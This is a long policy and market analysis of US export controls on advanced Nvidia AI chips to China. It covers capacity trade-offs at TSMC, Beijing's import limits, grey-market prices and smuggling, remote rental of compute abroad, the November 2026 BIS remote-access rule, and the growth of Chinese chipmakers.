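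The case for separate supply chains is strongest in packaging. CoWoS-S mounts the processor and memory on a single piece of silicon, whereas CoWoS-L uses small silicon bridges set in another material. The two types share machines for cutting and attaching chips but need different steps to make the layer that connects them. The American company Amkor was also reportedly packaging most of the H200s for China, which would have eased the pressure on TSMC. But the separation isn't permanent, since Nvidia's Jensen Huang announced plans in early 2025 to convert CoWoS-S capacity to CoWoS-L.

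Events in March 2026 count against Howell's strongest claim. According to IFP, Nvidia reportedly stopped making H200s while it waited for Beijing to approve imports, and moved the TSMC capacity to Vera Rubin. Huang said a few weeks later that H200 production would restart. Large customers reserve capacity years ahead but can decide much later which chips to make with it. These reports suggest that Nvidia could move capacity between the two chips, though they don't show how many Rubins it gained.

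Howell himself writes that Nvidia is prioritizing newer chips for American clients when it allocates capacity. That would make little sense if the H200 and the newer chips shared none of that capacity. He also doesn't discuss the B200, which has the same memory as the H200 and is the basis of IFP's main estimate.

IFP has the better evidence that making H200s in 2026 reduced the supply of other chips, but the size of the reduction is much less certain. The estimate will become less relevant as Nvidia stops making B200s. Once Rubin replaces them, the H200 and the main American chip will use different memory stacks and compete only for capacity at the factories that make them.

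Part of CSIS's case is about the role of government rather than engineering. Howell thinks the government should not direct a private company's production, and he cites the price and route controls on American transport and telecommunications that the federal government began to abandon in the 1970s. This argument doesn't settle whether exports to China take chips from American buyers.

### The H200s that China did not take

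China's restrictions kept sales far below the American limit. In January 2026, Chinese customs officials told agents that H200s were not allowed into the country, according to CSIS, and the government told technology companies to stop ordering them. The government later let a few firms import some, while encouraging them to use Chinese chips.

Nvidia sold $2.4 billion worth of licensed Hopper chips to China in the quarter to October 2026, according to Mathur's *Nvidia stops shipping Hopper AI chips to China despite US approval* (2026). At $27,000 each, that would be about 89,000 chips. Colette Kress, then Nvidia's interim chief executive, told investors on 17 November that the shipments had ended but didn't explain why.

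Many other H200s did not reach any data centre. The Vanguard USA (2026) cites a Reuters report from November that about 600,000 were stuck in Hong Kong because Beijing had not approved large-scale imports. For comparison, OpenAI had compute equal to about two million H200s at the end of 2025, according to IFP.

In the simple model, a chip that one buyer cannot have goes straight to another, so the model doesn't account for these chips. Capacity at TSMC went to a new use within weeks, but finished chips of an older generation have been harder to sell. If their owners eventually sell them elsewhere, the world will have lost some months of their use. If they don't, it will have lost both the chips and whatever else manufacturers could have made with the same memory.

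### Nvidia's sales without China

Nvidia has long said that it can sell chips barred from China to buyers elsewhere. When BIS tightened its export rules in 2023, the company told investors that growth in other regions would more than offset the sales it expected to lose in China.

Kress made a similar claim on 17 November 2026, the day after BIS announced its new controls. She said Nvidia expected its performance to remain strong "with demand far exceeding supply", according to NDTV Profit's *'Momentum Is Real'*. Nvidia forecast revenue of $130 billion for the following quarter, up 12% from the one just ended. Mathur reports that the forecast included no revenue from data-centre compute in China.

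The loss of direct sales to China is too small to be much of a test of the claim, since the $2.4 billion of Hopper chips was only about 2% of Nvidia's data-centre revenue for the quarter. Nvidia probably earns much more from chips for data centres in other countries that rent to Chinese companies. The investment bank Jefferies forecast that the November rules might reduce Nvidia's data-centre revenue by $44 billion to $62 billion in the next year, according to The Vanguard USA. That is 10 to 14% of a year's data-centre revenue at the latest quarter's rate. Kress, by contrast, said that the rules would not affect total revenue because of the backlog of orders for Vera Rubin and other advanced chips.

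Her explanation matches the earlier example of a fixed price and a queue, in which an export ban shortens the queue but doesn't change the seller's revenue. Nvidia's gross margin forecast also fits this example. According to NDTV Profit, the company expected a margin of 71 to 72% in the following quarter, the same as it had forecast before the rules, so it apparently didn't expect to have to cut prices to find other buyers.

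Nvidia also has good reason not to cut production. It has committed to buy $203 billion worth of components and manufacturing capacity in its next financial year alone, according to Tom's Hardware. It would lose a great deal of money by leaving them unused.

Kress was speaking to investors who wanted reassurance, and the rules were one day old. Her claim would be better supported if customers outside China received their orders sooner, or if chips meant for Chinese users turned up in other markets, than by revenue growth alone. Demand for AI chips is rising anyway, so Nvidia could grow quickly and still sell less than it would have without the controls.

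### Resales and rents after the November 2026 rule

The November rule requires many overseas data centres with substantial Chinese business to get a licence before buying advanced American chips. Within days, sellers of such chips were approaching potential buyers in unusually large numbers, according to a CNBC report cited in Mint's *US closed cloud loophole for China*. Some discussions involved thousands of B300s, apparently bought for data centres that planned to rent to Chinese companies.

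Jack Duhamel, president of the online marketplace GPU Mart, said the extra listings were a direct result of the rule. One seller had given the rule as the reason for selling. *US moves to ‘close off indirect access’ as Nvidia B300s hit resale* (Stan, 2026) also reports GPU Mart's claim. The reports name no confirmed buyers, so they are evidence that the chips were for sale, but not yet that they had been sold.

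A data centre can change customers without selling its chips. A chip in Singapore that served a Chinese company can serve an American one the next day, if the connection is fast enough for the work. Ronit Jain, chief executive of the New York start-up Liquid Compute, told Bloomberg that Asian cloud companies with Chinese clients had spare capacity and were trying to sell it in the United States. He declined to name the companies or their new customers, according to the version of the story in The Business Times.

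Liquid Compute's index of B300 rents fell from $7.72 an hour at the end of October to $7.19 in late November. Jain said an influx of supply should lower the price, and the model also predicts lower prices at home when buyers in the target country lose access. But according to Jain, the price was already falling in October, before BIS announced the rule. Some of the later fall may therefore have had other causes.

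The number of chips on offer is another reason for doubt. Freedom Bunker's *Nvidia B300 Servers Hit $3 Million In China’s Grey Market* (2026), citing the South China Morning Post, puts the US price of a server with eight B300s at about $770,000 to $1.2 million. Even 5,000 of the chips would be worth less than 1% of Nvidia's data-centre sales in a single quarter. A small amount of spare capacity could still move short-term rents if most other chips were already under contract. The index also comes from one young company, which is building an exchange for trading compute, and the explanation for the fall is Jain's own.

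Another price series partly supports this. EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) puts the B300 at $10.85 an hour on 28 November, down 5.7% from a week earlier. Over the same week, the B200 rose 4.7% to $9.52, and H100 and H200 rents also rose. A general fall in demand would probably have lowered all four prices. A fall in the B300 price alone would be expected if the new supply were mostly B300s.

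However, this series puts the B300's rental price about 50% higher than Liquid Compute's index did a few days earlier, and one week is a very short time. The two sources may cover different kinds of rental, so their prices cannot be combined into one trend. The only finding common to both is that the B300 became cheaper in late November.

Goldman Sachs analyst Sean Johnstone described the result as a temporary glut, according to Freedom Bunker. After the rule, he had seen an unusual number of advanced GPUs come up for resale, especially B300 systems, and data centres had already installed many of them. A temporary glut is consistent with a market in which other buyers are short of chips and need only time to arrange contracts.

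Other chips have been slower to find new users. According to Leon's *Nvidia Sellers Cut Off Cloud Providers That Rent Even a Single GPU*, which relays reports from the Financial Times and CNBC, Nvidia had server makers hold back deliveries to buyers in four South-East Asian countries, including Singapore and Malaysia. Sellers also reportedly began refusing cloud companies that rented any capacity to Chinese clients, whereas Nvidia's earlier limit had been half of a company's GPUs. Servers sit unused while they await clearance, and a data centre that has lost both its Chinese clients and its next delivery may take a while to replace either.

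In China, by contrast, one reseller said the cost of renting a B300 server had risen by nearly 10% since mid-November, according to Freedom Bunker. The model predicts both the fall in rents outside China and the rise inside it when a government closes a route into the target country.

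## Prices, shortages and ways round the controls in China

Chinese companies cannot legally buy Nvidia's newest chips, and those that buy them anyway pay several times the American price. In October 2026 a B300 "rack" reportedly sold for $2.8 million in China and about $600,000 elsewhere (Tom's Hardware, *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China*). The "rack" is almost certainly one server with eight B300 chips, since a full rack can hold dozens. The Standard's *Prices of Nvidia's B300 server at US$1 million in China* (2026), a Reuters report from April, put the American price of an eight-chip server at about $550,000. If so, each chip cost about $350,000 in China and $75,000 elsewhere.

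### How the price gap grew

The price gap between China and the United States was much smaller in 2025. That July, a server with eight B200s cost 3 to 3.5 million yuan in China ($420,000 to $490,000), about 50% more than in the United States, according to the Financial Times, as reported in Tom's Hardware's *Chinese companies allegedly smuggled in $1bn worth of Nvidia AI chips* (2025). The B300 went on sale two months later, and by the end of the year it cost only slightly more in China.

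Its Chinese price then rose about fivefold in a year. *Nvidia's banned AI servers are selling for $1.1 million* (Thubron) gives the price in mid-2026, again from the Financial Times. *Export-banned Nvidia Blackwell B300 servers are openly for sale in China* (Ferreira, 2026) gives the prices that traders quoted to the Washington Post in November.

| Date | Price in China | Price in the US | Ratio | Source |
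|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late 2025 | about $0.59m | $0.5m | 1.2 | The Standard, Thubron |
| April 2026 | $1m | $0.55m | 1.8 | The Standard |
| Mid-2026 | $1.1m | $0.4m | 2.8 | Thubron |
| October 2026 | $2.8m | $0.6m | 4.7 | Tom's Hardware |
| November 2026 | $3m to $3.4m | $0.5m to $0.6m | 5 to 7 | Ferreira |
| Early December 2026 | $3m | $0.77m to $1.2m | 2.5 to 4 | Freedom Bunker |

The American price varies more between sources than the Chinese one, perhaps because servers come with different memory, networking and support. A reasonable estimate for October is that the Chinese price was about five times the American price, but with the highest American price in the table it would be only about 2.3 times.

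The Chinese figures are also mostly asking prices. People in the trade warned in Hindustan Times' *Nvidia's restricted AI servers advertised for $3 million in China* that many online sellers could be middlemen or scammers. Still, several groups of reporters heard similar prices from different traders.

Most of the increase came before the American rule of 16 November. Blackwell servers cost more than 20 million yuan (about $3 million) by the end of October, according to CNA's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval*. Resellers later said the price had held at around 22 million yuan for several weeks. The new rule therefore can't explain most of the gap, although traders may have expected something like it.

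Tighter enforcement and rising demand had been pushing prices up since the spring. Traders told Reuters that supply shrank after American prosecutors charged a co-founder of Supermicro, one of Nvidia's server partners, in March. Chinese AI models' share of the text that AI systems process worldwide had grown from 5% to 32% in a year, according to Morgan Stanley figures in The Standard. Their developers needed many more chips to handle the extra use.

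### The shortage in 2026

China's supply of AI chips in 2026 will be at most 3.5 million, while demand is well above 5 million, according to Tom's Hardware. Huawei accounts for about 1.6 million of the expected supply, Alibaba and Baidu together for about a million, and the chip designer Cambricon for 300,000. About a million of the 3.5 million come from factories outside China.

If these figures are right, at least 30% of the demand will go unmet. But the article doesn't name the source of the totals, and a weak chip counts the same as a strong one in them. "Demand" presumably means what companies would buy at ordinary prices, since far fewer companies would pay $350,000 for a B300.

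Some companies wait instead. Buyers such as the AI developer DeepSeek face delays of more than a year for the latest Chinese chips, according to a Maybank analyst in The Straits Times' *Jensen Huang is back*. Others accept older hardware. A Shenzhen reseller that had run out of B300 servers could offer only chips such as the H200, H100 and A100, according to 方 (2026) in *美封殺AI算力 輝達伺服器傳中國黑市炒至300萬美元*.

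### Why renting was once cheaper in China

In 2024, the press reported that renting an A100 cost less in China than in the United States. This is consistent with the prices above because the A100 went on sale in 2020, more than two years before the first controls. Chinese companies had time to buy it legally and could keep those chips after the controls began.

The rent for an old chip depends on how many are in the country and how much local developers want them. Suppose that the target country in the earlier example already has 20 chips when the export ban begins, and that its buyers want 35 − P chips at price P. The chips then sell for 15 each, compared with 20 at home. If demand there later grows to 80 − P, the price rises to 60, three times the home price, even though the ban hasn't changed.

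Rents and sale prices can also diverge for the same chip. In April 2026, when a B300 server cost nearly twice as much to buy in China as in the United States, Chinese companies could rent one for up to 190,000 yuan a month on a one-year contract, according to The Standard. If that was the rent for a full eight-chip server, it comes to about $4.65 per chip per hour. The American index mentioned earlier stood at $7.72 in October. The comparison is rough because the months and contract terms differ, but it doesn't suggest that Chinese renters paid a premium close to the one buyers paid.

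This is probably because Chinese companies could still rent Blackwells abroad. Few of them would pay much more to rent a chip in Shanghai than one in Malaysia, unless their data had to stay in China. Rents in China could rise further if these companies lost access to data centres abroad.

Freedom Bunker calculates that a B300 server in China now costs as much as renting one continuously for about six years at the American rate. Few companies would buy at that price if they could rent as many chips as they wanted.

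### Smuggling

The Financial Times found that at least $1 billion worth of banned Nvidia chips reached China in about three months after the US restricted the H20 in April 2025, according to Tom's Hardware. This is the clearest figure for the volume of smuggling, and it is based on sales contracts, company filings and interviews with people involved in the deals. If spent entirely on B200 servers at the Chinese price, $1 billion would have bought 16,000 to 19,000 chips.

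This is a minimum for one unusual quarter, when buyers had just lost access to the H20, so multiplying it by four could give the wrong yearly total. The number that arrived in 2026 may also have been different, because enforcement was tighter.

Investigations since then suggest much larger sums could be involved. According to the newsletter ChinaTalk, the Commerce and Justice Departments have confirmed a criminal investigation of Megaspeed, a Singapore company that reportedly bought at least $7.5 billion worth of Nvidia chips. The Insider's *WP* puts Megaspeed's purchases at about $4.8 billion over two years. Neither figure shows how many chips went to China, because Megaspeed may also have bought chips for data centres elsewhere. Hindustan Times, citing Bloomberg, reported that two Chinese companies had installed restricted Nvidia Blackwell chips at a data centre in Shanghai.

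The profit on each server has grown. In mid-2025 a seller could make a little over $100,000 on a B200 server. At October 2026 prices, the gap on a B300 server was $2.2 million before costs. An anonymous trader told the New York Post that people in the business had earned around $15 million a month. The claim is unverified, but at October 2026 prices about seven servers a month would bring in that much before costs.

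Tighter enforcement can raise or lower smugglers' total earnings. In the fixed-supply example, if 15 chips get through the ban, the price gap is 7.5 and the smugglers earn 112.5 in total. If enforcement cuts the flow to 10 chips, the gap doubles to 15 and they earn 150. If it cuts the flow to 5, the gap widens to 22.5, but their earnings fall back to 112.5. A Shenzhen trader quoted in The Insider said that restrictions push up the price, but that beyond a certain point few people want to buy, which is bad for business.

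High prices might mean that fewer chips are arriving and that the remaining buyers are desperate, so they aren't proof that smuggling is growing. Nvidia says it provides no service or support for smuggled servers, which makes them worth less to their owners than legal ones.

### Chips designed to fall under the threshold

Legal sales have probably brought far more American chips into China than smuggling has. When BIS first set limits on chip performance in 2022, Nvidia designed versions that stayed within them. The H800, a slightly modified H100, was on sale in China for nearly seven months before BIS blocked it, according to IFP. Nvidia then designed the H20 to meet the stricter limits of October 2023.

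IFP estimates that China had about a million H20s by early 2025. By then, ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had ordered 1.3 million more for over $16 billion.

The H20 had much less processing power than the H100, but it had fast memory. In inference, a chip often spends more time fetching the model's numbers from memory than multiplying them. IFP found the H20 about 20% faster than the banned H100 at inference, although it was slow at training. The rule had limited processing power but not memory bandwidth, so Nvidia could comply by cutting processing power alone. IFP proposed a limit on memory bandwidth as well, and the January 2026 rule includes one.

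The H20 was still much less powerful than a standard chip. The H200, which the US later allowed Nvidia to sell to China, is roughly six times as powerful as the H20, according to Reuters' *Nvidia aims to begin H200 chip shipments to China by mid-February* (2025).

### Gaming and workstation cards

Chinese companies have also bought more than a million Nvidia gaming and workstation cards in 2026 to make up for the chips they can't get, according to Tom's Hardware. Most were RTX Pro 6000D, RTX Pro 5000 and RTX 5090 cards. They are useful mainly for simpler work such as prefill, the stage in which a model processes a user's request before it starts to answer.

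Buyers have pushed up these prices too. The RTX Pro 6000D, which Nvidia no longer makes, has reportedly doubled in price in China. The price of a similar card with 96 gigabytes of memory, the RTX 6000 Pro, rose from around 50,000 yuan at the start of the year to as much as 130,000 by the summer, according to Thubron.

The first commercial deliveries of Nvidia's next card for China, the RTX Pro 5500, are due in early 2027. Chinese customers have ordered more than six million, at least twice as many as Nvidia can reportedly make that year. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent account for more than three million of these, at about $11,400 a card. Customers who expect rationing often ask for more than they need, so the orders probably overstate real demand. Some of Nvidia's partners might get only 5 to 10% of what they asked for.

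An RTX Pro 5500 is a poor substitute for a B300 in large training runs. The B300 has 3.4 times as much memory and moves data to and from it 5.7 times as fast. It also has NVLink, Nvidia's fast connection between chips, which the RTX card lacks. In large training runs, thousands of chips constantly exchange results, so slow connections leave chips idle. A company with plenty of RTX cards could still use them to answer users' requests and free its better chips for training.

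### Remote access: a fifth or a third of China's compute

Renting chips abroad became common because it was unclear whether the October 2023 rule on third countries covered data centres that kept the chips and sold their computing power to Chinese customers. Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand soon became some of the largest importers of AI chips, according to National Law Review.

ChinaTalk estimates that by November 2026 Chinese companies were renting the equivalent of about 1.2 million H100s abroad, which it puts at a fifth of China's total compute and a third of the compute China can use to train its most advanced models. The second share is higher because it excludes chips in small clusters, which hold a larger share of the chips in China than of those rented abroad. The two shares imply a total of about 6 million H100-equivalents, of which about 3.6 million would be suitable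 for training the most advanced models.

Sigrid Wang of Hutong Research, a Chinese advisory firm, told The Straits Times that overseas data centres supply roughly 30% of the AI compute available to Chinese firms. That figure seems to refer to all compute, so it conflicts with ChinaTalk's estimate of a fifth. ChinaTalk itself estimated more than a third in April.

ChinaTalk calculated its lower share with a new model of China's total compute, so the lower figure doesn't mean that Chinese companies were renting less. The research group Epoch AI tracks overseas sites whose tenants are probably Chinese. Capacity at these sites grew by about 700,000 H100-equivalents between January and October, and about 94% of the capacity is at three sites in Johor, a Malaysian state next to Singapore.

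The amount of rented compute is better established than its share. IFP projected about a million H100-equivalents for the end of 2026, close to ChinaTalk's 1.2 million. The share also depends on how many Chinese-made and smuggled chips are in use in China, and these are much harder to count from outside. ChinaTalk says its figures are illustrative. A fifth of all compute and a third of the compute for leading models are reasonable working estimates, because ChinaTalk explains what each share includes.

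Forecasts of growth differ more. IFP expected that, without the new rule, rented compute would almost triple in a year, to 2.8 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2027. According to ChinaTalk, the research firm SemiAnalysis expected the largest Chinese cloud companies to double their overseas leasing by 2029. The forecasts differ partly because SemiAnalysis measured electrical power, and newer chips do more work with the same power. If IFP is right, the rule could keep Chinese companies from adding more compute than they were renting when it took effect.

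Renting GPUs was already getting harder before the rule, partly because Nvidia had capped the Chinese share of its cloud partners' business. Tom's Hardware reported a proposal that the Chinese developer Moonshot pay 30 to 50% more upfront than a non-Chinese customer. Data-centre owners and their lenders were charging for the risk of a ban.

### Signs of Blackwell chips in Chinese models

Six leading models from four Chinese developers appear to have been trained with Blackwell chips, according to an analysis by former OpenAI employee Will DePue, cited by ChinaTalk. DePue found patterns in the models' published weights (the numbers that make up a finished model) that suggest the use of Blackwell hardware, as The Indian Express explains.

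The patterns are technical evidence that doesn't depend on anonymous sources. They also agree with earlier claims from American officials, including a White House statement that Moonshot had used Blackwells at a facility in Thailand. But the evidence is indirect, and the press reports say only that the patterns "suggest" Blackwell training. Someone would need to rule out other causes, for instance by checking whether models trained on known hardware show the same patterns.

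The published numbers are the result of the whole training process, so even a certain match might reflect only the last stage. It also would not show how many chips the developer used or where they were. Location matters for judging the controls, because a Blackwell in Shanghai must have been smuggled, while many companies believed that renting one in Malaysia was legal.

### The rule of 16 November 2026

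The rule, in force since 19 November, applies to anyone who exports or transfers advanced AI chips, or servers containing them, for use in a data centre outside the United States. A licence is necessary if the data centre gives too much computing power to companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent company is in a restricted country. The restricted countries are China, including Macau, and other countries under American arms restrictions, such as Russia, Iran and North Korea.

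The limit is a total processing performance of 12 million, added up over all the chips that such companies can use. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the limit equals about 760 H100s, or about 330 of the faster B200s. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that BIS counts data centres that share their work as one. So companies can't avoid the limit by splitting a large cluster between linked buildings.

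The rule applies to the owners of data centres as well as their suppliers. If an operator starts renting its existing chips to Chinese companies, BIS treats the change of use as a new transfer that needs a licence. This includes American companies' data centres abroad, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026). Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) adds that the rule also covers computing power used to train models for companies in the restricted countries. A Chinese developer therefore could not avoid the licence requirement by paying someone else to train its models.

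Suppliers have to ask data centres who their customers are and who owns those customers. If a data centre refuses to answer, the supplier has to assume there is a problem and resolve it before shipping.

BIS also requires a licence for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whatever the buyer plans to do with them. Buyers headquartered in the United States are exempt if the supplier sends BIS monthly reports. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) lists a further requirement for the United Arab Emirates, with an exception for preapproved companies.

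The main deadlines are:

- 19 December 2026: the end of a 30-day period for completing shipments that were already on their way.
- 19 January 2027: the last day for public comments on the rule.
- 17 February 2027: the end of the 90 days that existing data centres have to get a licence if they want to keep serving Chinese customers above the limit.

The rule has probably not yet taken many working chips away from Chinese users, because the deadline is not until February. The price changes in November reflect cancelled deliveries and worries about the future more than a loss of existing compute. It is unclear what will happen to an operator that misses the deadline. BIS says it could face future export restrictions, which would hurt a company that needs more chips but might not stop it from using the ones it already has.

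#### Gaps in the rule

The rule does not cover data centres inside the United States, so a Chinese company could still rent chips in Virginia, although ChinaTalk expects BIS to clarify this. It also exempts data centres that Chinese companies use only for "commercial recommender systems", which choose products or videos to show users. DayOne, which runs the two largest Johor sites, gets 69% of its revenue from a company with a leading short-video platform. ChinaTalk thinks this is probably ByteDance, the owner of TikTok. Such a company could legitimately need many chips for recommendations, and inspectors might struggle to tell whether some of those chips were also training a chatbot.

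WilmerHale also considers it unclear whether BIS has the legal authority for every part of the new rule. BIS had earlier advised that its rules didn't cover the sale of computing power as a service. It then supported a bill, the Remote Access Security Act, that would give it authority over such sales. The House of Representatives has passed the bill, but the Senate has not. BIS now says that the 2023 rule already banned these rentals, which surprised much of the industry, according to National Law Review.

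#### Enforcement so far

Companies have reacted to the rule before the government has had much time to enforce it. Besides the halted deliveries to South-East Asia, The Straits Times reported that bankers stopped work on a $480 million loan for Nvidia chips at a Malaysian data centre that would have served ByteDance. Before the rule, the American company Oracle cancelled a reported five-year lease of 100,000 chips to Tencent after US officials raised concerns.

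BIS had also been blocking some projects through the older licensing system. ByteDance and Alibaba applied to buy 1.12 million H200s for their own data centres in Malaysia, Indonesia and Thailand, and BIS returned the applications without a decision. ChinaTalk notes that these chips would have roughly doubled the compute that Chinese companies had abroad.

BIS expects about a hundred extra licence applications a year under the new rule and will judge them case by case, but it has published no criteria for the data-centre licences. The rule's effect will depend on how many applications BIS approves. The Commerce Department has also threatened import restrictions and other measures against countries that tolerate evasion, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). ChinaTalk, which supports the rule, doubts that the department will enforce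 it fully.

A separate part of the rule affects chips that Chinese companies design and foreign factories make. Factories could previously accept a designer's assurance that a chip fell outside the controls, but BIS has restricted this. TSMC and Samsung have paused some shipments to ByteDance, Baidu and the phone maker Xiaomi, according to a Financial Times report cited by ChinaTalk. According to IFP, Huawei violated the controls by obtaining more than two million processor dies from TSMC through other companies before BIS tightened these checks in early 2025.

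### China's own import limits

Chinese government decisions caused part of the shortage. In 2025 the US government agreed to let Nvidia sell the H20 again, and the company promised Chinese customers about 700,000 of them. Chinese officials then told companies to stop buying the chips, citing security concerns, and the chips sat unused, according to The Decoder's *Nvidia's H20 AI chips for China stuck in limbo after Beijing ban*.

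The H200 faced the same obstacle in 2026. Early in the year, the US Commerce Department approved the sale of nearly 580,000 Nvidia chips to Chinese companies, according to The Insider. In July, the technology publication The Information reported that Beijing might approve fewer than 200,000 H200s in total. Officials wanted companies to use the H200s for training and Chinese chips for inference. By November, about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong, according to CNA. Several large internet companies had received only about 10,000 each, and small numbers had arrived by indirect routes.

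An H200 has about the same processing power as an H100, so the 600,000 H200s in Hong Kong are equal to half the compute that ChinaTalk thinks Chinese companies were renting abroad. Beijing could increase China's compute by about a tenth by letting them in, if data centres had the space and electricity to run them.

The Chinese government has accepted this loss because it wants its companies to buy from Chinese chipmakers and not depend on American technology. In late 2025, according to Reuters, officials considered a rule that would have made companies buy a set number of Chinese chips with each H200.

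When both governments limit the same chip, the tighter limit determines how many can enter China legally. If the United States allows 787,500 H200s, IFP's estimate of the January cap, and Beijing allows 200,000, then only 200,000 can enter, and raising the American limit would not change that. Beijing's limit was the tighter one for most of 2026, until Nvidia ended its shipments in November.

A server with eight H200s cost more than 6 million yuan (about $900,000) in mainland China at the end of October, three times as much as a year earlier. During that year the United States went from banning the chip to licensing it, which should have made it cheaper. At the reported legal price of $27,000 each, eight H200s would cost $216,000 without the rest of the server. Even a complete server with much newer B300 chips cost less than $900,000 in the United States, by most accounts.

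American policy still affects the H200's price indirectly, because companies that can't get Blackwells compete for H200s, which raises what they will pay. Reuters' sources said that uncertainty over H200 imports had also helped push up the price of the B300, a Blackwell chip, in the spring.

US export controls are the main barrier to buying the B300 in China. Chinese law doesn't ban its sale, and traders offer it openly in Shenzhen. If Beijing approved the H200s in Hong Kong, some buyers would probably settle for them and the B300 would become cheaper, but it would still cost more than in the United States.

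## How chip production responds over several years

Over several years, a restriction may influence whether companies build new chip factories or cancel planned ones. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that AI developers wait longer for larger amounts of extra compute, because a small order needs only a contract while a very large one needs new factories.

| What has to happen | Developer's spending on compute | Wait |
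|---|---|---|
| Rent chips | under $30 million | almost none |
| Buy chips | $30 million to $1 billion | about 6 months |
| Build a data centre | about $3 billion | 1 to 2 years |
| Build a very large data centre or a power plant | $10 billion to $30 billion | 2 to 3 years |
| Upgrade an existing chip factory | about $30 billion | about 2 years |
| Build a new leading-edge chip factory | about $300 billion | 4 to 5 years |

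Renting or buying chips doesn't increase world supply in the short run, because the developer gets chips that manufacturers have already made or will soon finish. For about six months after a restriction, buyers can do little except compete for those chips. New data centres don't add chips either, but they are needed to run any extra ones. Companies occasionally build a data centre much faster than the time given in the table, as xAI did when it finished Colossus in 122 days.

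Total chip output changes only when chipmakers upgrade factories or build new ones. An upgrade takes about two years because the machines, largely from ASML, take 12 to 18 months to arrive, and engineers then have to install them and reduce the share of faulty chips. Construction alone took about two and a half years for new factories in the United States between 2010 and 2020, and permits can add more time. If a restriction changed chipmakers' plans in November 2026, output from upgraded factories would change in late 2028 and output from new ones in 2030 or 2031.

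Epoch AI expected the growth of compute to slow even without restrictions, because each tenfold increase in compute would add about a year to the wait. A slowdown around 2030 would therefore be weak evidence that a restriction had worked.

### What a lost market does to investment

An export ban removes some of the customers a new factory would have served, so chipmakers may build less. In the earlier supply-and-demand example, suppose that producers supply 9P − 170 chips at price P once they have had several years to adjust. Without restrictions, they still make 100 chips at a price of 30. After an export ban, the home price settles at 28.2 and they make only 83.6. The target country loses 20 chips, but home buyers gain just 3.6, because producers make 16.4 fewer.

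The target country also has a reason to build its own factories. World supply would end up higher than before the ban if those factories made more than 16.4 chips that they wouldn't otherwise have made, and if those chips were as powerful as the ones they replaced.

Nvidia has lost sales in China, which provided 20 to 25% of its revenue before the controls, according to McGuire's *China's AI Chip Deficit*, a December 2025 analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations. The research firm IDC counted 678,000 Nvidia AI chips shipped in China in the first half of 2026, down 44% from a year earlier, according to The Standard's *Nvidia's China AI-chip share falls as Huawei closes gap, report finds*. That was 34% of the market, although Jensen Huang had said in the spring that Nvidia's share was zero. Huang may have left out the weaker workstation cards, but IDC didn't say which products it counted.

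There is little sign so far that the loss of Chinese orders has reduced investment. Nvidia had more orders from other countries than it could fill, and CNAS found in May 2026 that chip production had replaced electricity as the tightest limit on AI companies' expansion. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia will produce 5.9 million AI chips in 2026, after selling 4.5 million in 2025. The three big memory makers plan to spend hundreds of billions of dollars on factories by 2030. A chipmaker has little reason to cancel a factory while other customers are waiting. If demand elsewhere fell to the level of capacity, the missing Chinese orders would begin to affect investment.

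A company can also cut research when it loses revenue. *Overly Stringent Export Controls Chip Away at American AI Leadership* (2025), from ITIF, a Washington technology think tank, argues that the American market alone is too small to pay for each new generation of chips. It cites the $5.5 billion that Nvidia lost when the government restricted the H20, which equals only about 5% of Nvidia's data-centre revenue in a single quarter of late 2026. The argument may apply better to companies that make chip factory equipment, which ITIF says also bear real costs from the controls.

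### How many chips Chinese companies make

Huawei was close behind Nvidia in China in the first half of 2026, according to IDC. The figures marked "about" come from multiplying IDC's percentages by its total of 2.008 million.

| Designer | Chips shipped in China, January to June 2026 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | 678,000 | 34% |
| Huawei | 572,000 | 28% |
| T-Head (Alibaba) | about 140,000 | 7% |
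| Cambricon | about 100,000 | 5% |
| Kunlunxin (Baidu) | about 80,000 | 4% |
| Hygon | about 60,000 | 3% |
| Others | about 380,000 | 19% |

Huawei had shipped just over 300,000 in the same months of 2025. TrendForce, another research firm, forecast that Chinese suppliers and the internet companies' own chips would take 79% of China's AI server market in 2026, up from 66% in 2025 (Deng, 2026, *Huawei and Cambricon tighten grip on China’s AI chip market*).

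These figures are shares of a chip count or of a market, so they don't reflect how much weaker Chinese chips are. Epoch AI's central estimate is that Huawei will make 1.5 million Ascend AI chips in 2026, with the processing power of 880,000 H100s. Nvidia's 5.9 million chips have the processing power of about 23 million H100s. By this measure, Huawei's output is less than 4% of Nvidia's, or at most 6% if the uncertain inputs all favour Huawei.

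The smaller companies are growing quickly, some from almost nothing. Half-year revenue at the chip designer Biren rose nearly 2,000% from a year earlier, but only to $184 million, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's AI accelerator supplier Biren posts 2,000% year-over-year revenue growth*. In late 2025, JP Morgan analysts expected Cambricon to get 300,000 to 350,000 large chips from its Chinese manufacturer in 2026 and 450,000 to 480,000 in 2027, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's chip champions ramp up production of AI accelerators at domestic fabs*. By IDC's count, Cambricon shipped less than a third of the 2026 figure in the first six months of that year.

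### Money moving to Chinese chips

After the November 2026 rule on remote access, China's largest internet companies began to move money from Nvidia to Chinese suppliers. Tencent had planned to spend at least 30 billion yuan (about $4.5 billion) on Nvidia chips in 2027 and was considering moving up to half of that budget, according to The Straits Times' *Tencent, Alibaba, and ByteDance shift Nvidia budgets to domestic chips*, a Reuters report from December. Alibaba, which had planned to spend more than Tencent, was moving part of its budget and would put more into T-Head. ByteDance was making a similar change, spending more on its own chips and continuing to order from Huawei and Cambricon. None of the three had settled on an amount, because they didn't know how strictly Washington would enforce the rule.

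Chinese demand was already shifting toward domestic chips before the rule. In June, technology executives told Bloomberg Intelligence that they expected to spend 46% of their AI chip budgets on Chinese products over the next year, up from 30%. The Business Times' *Chinese AI chipmakers poised to gain from Beijing’s tech push* reports the survey and a government plan to spend 2 trillion yuan ($295 billion) on data centres over five years, with at least 80% of the technology coming from local suppliers.

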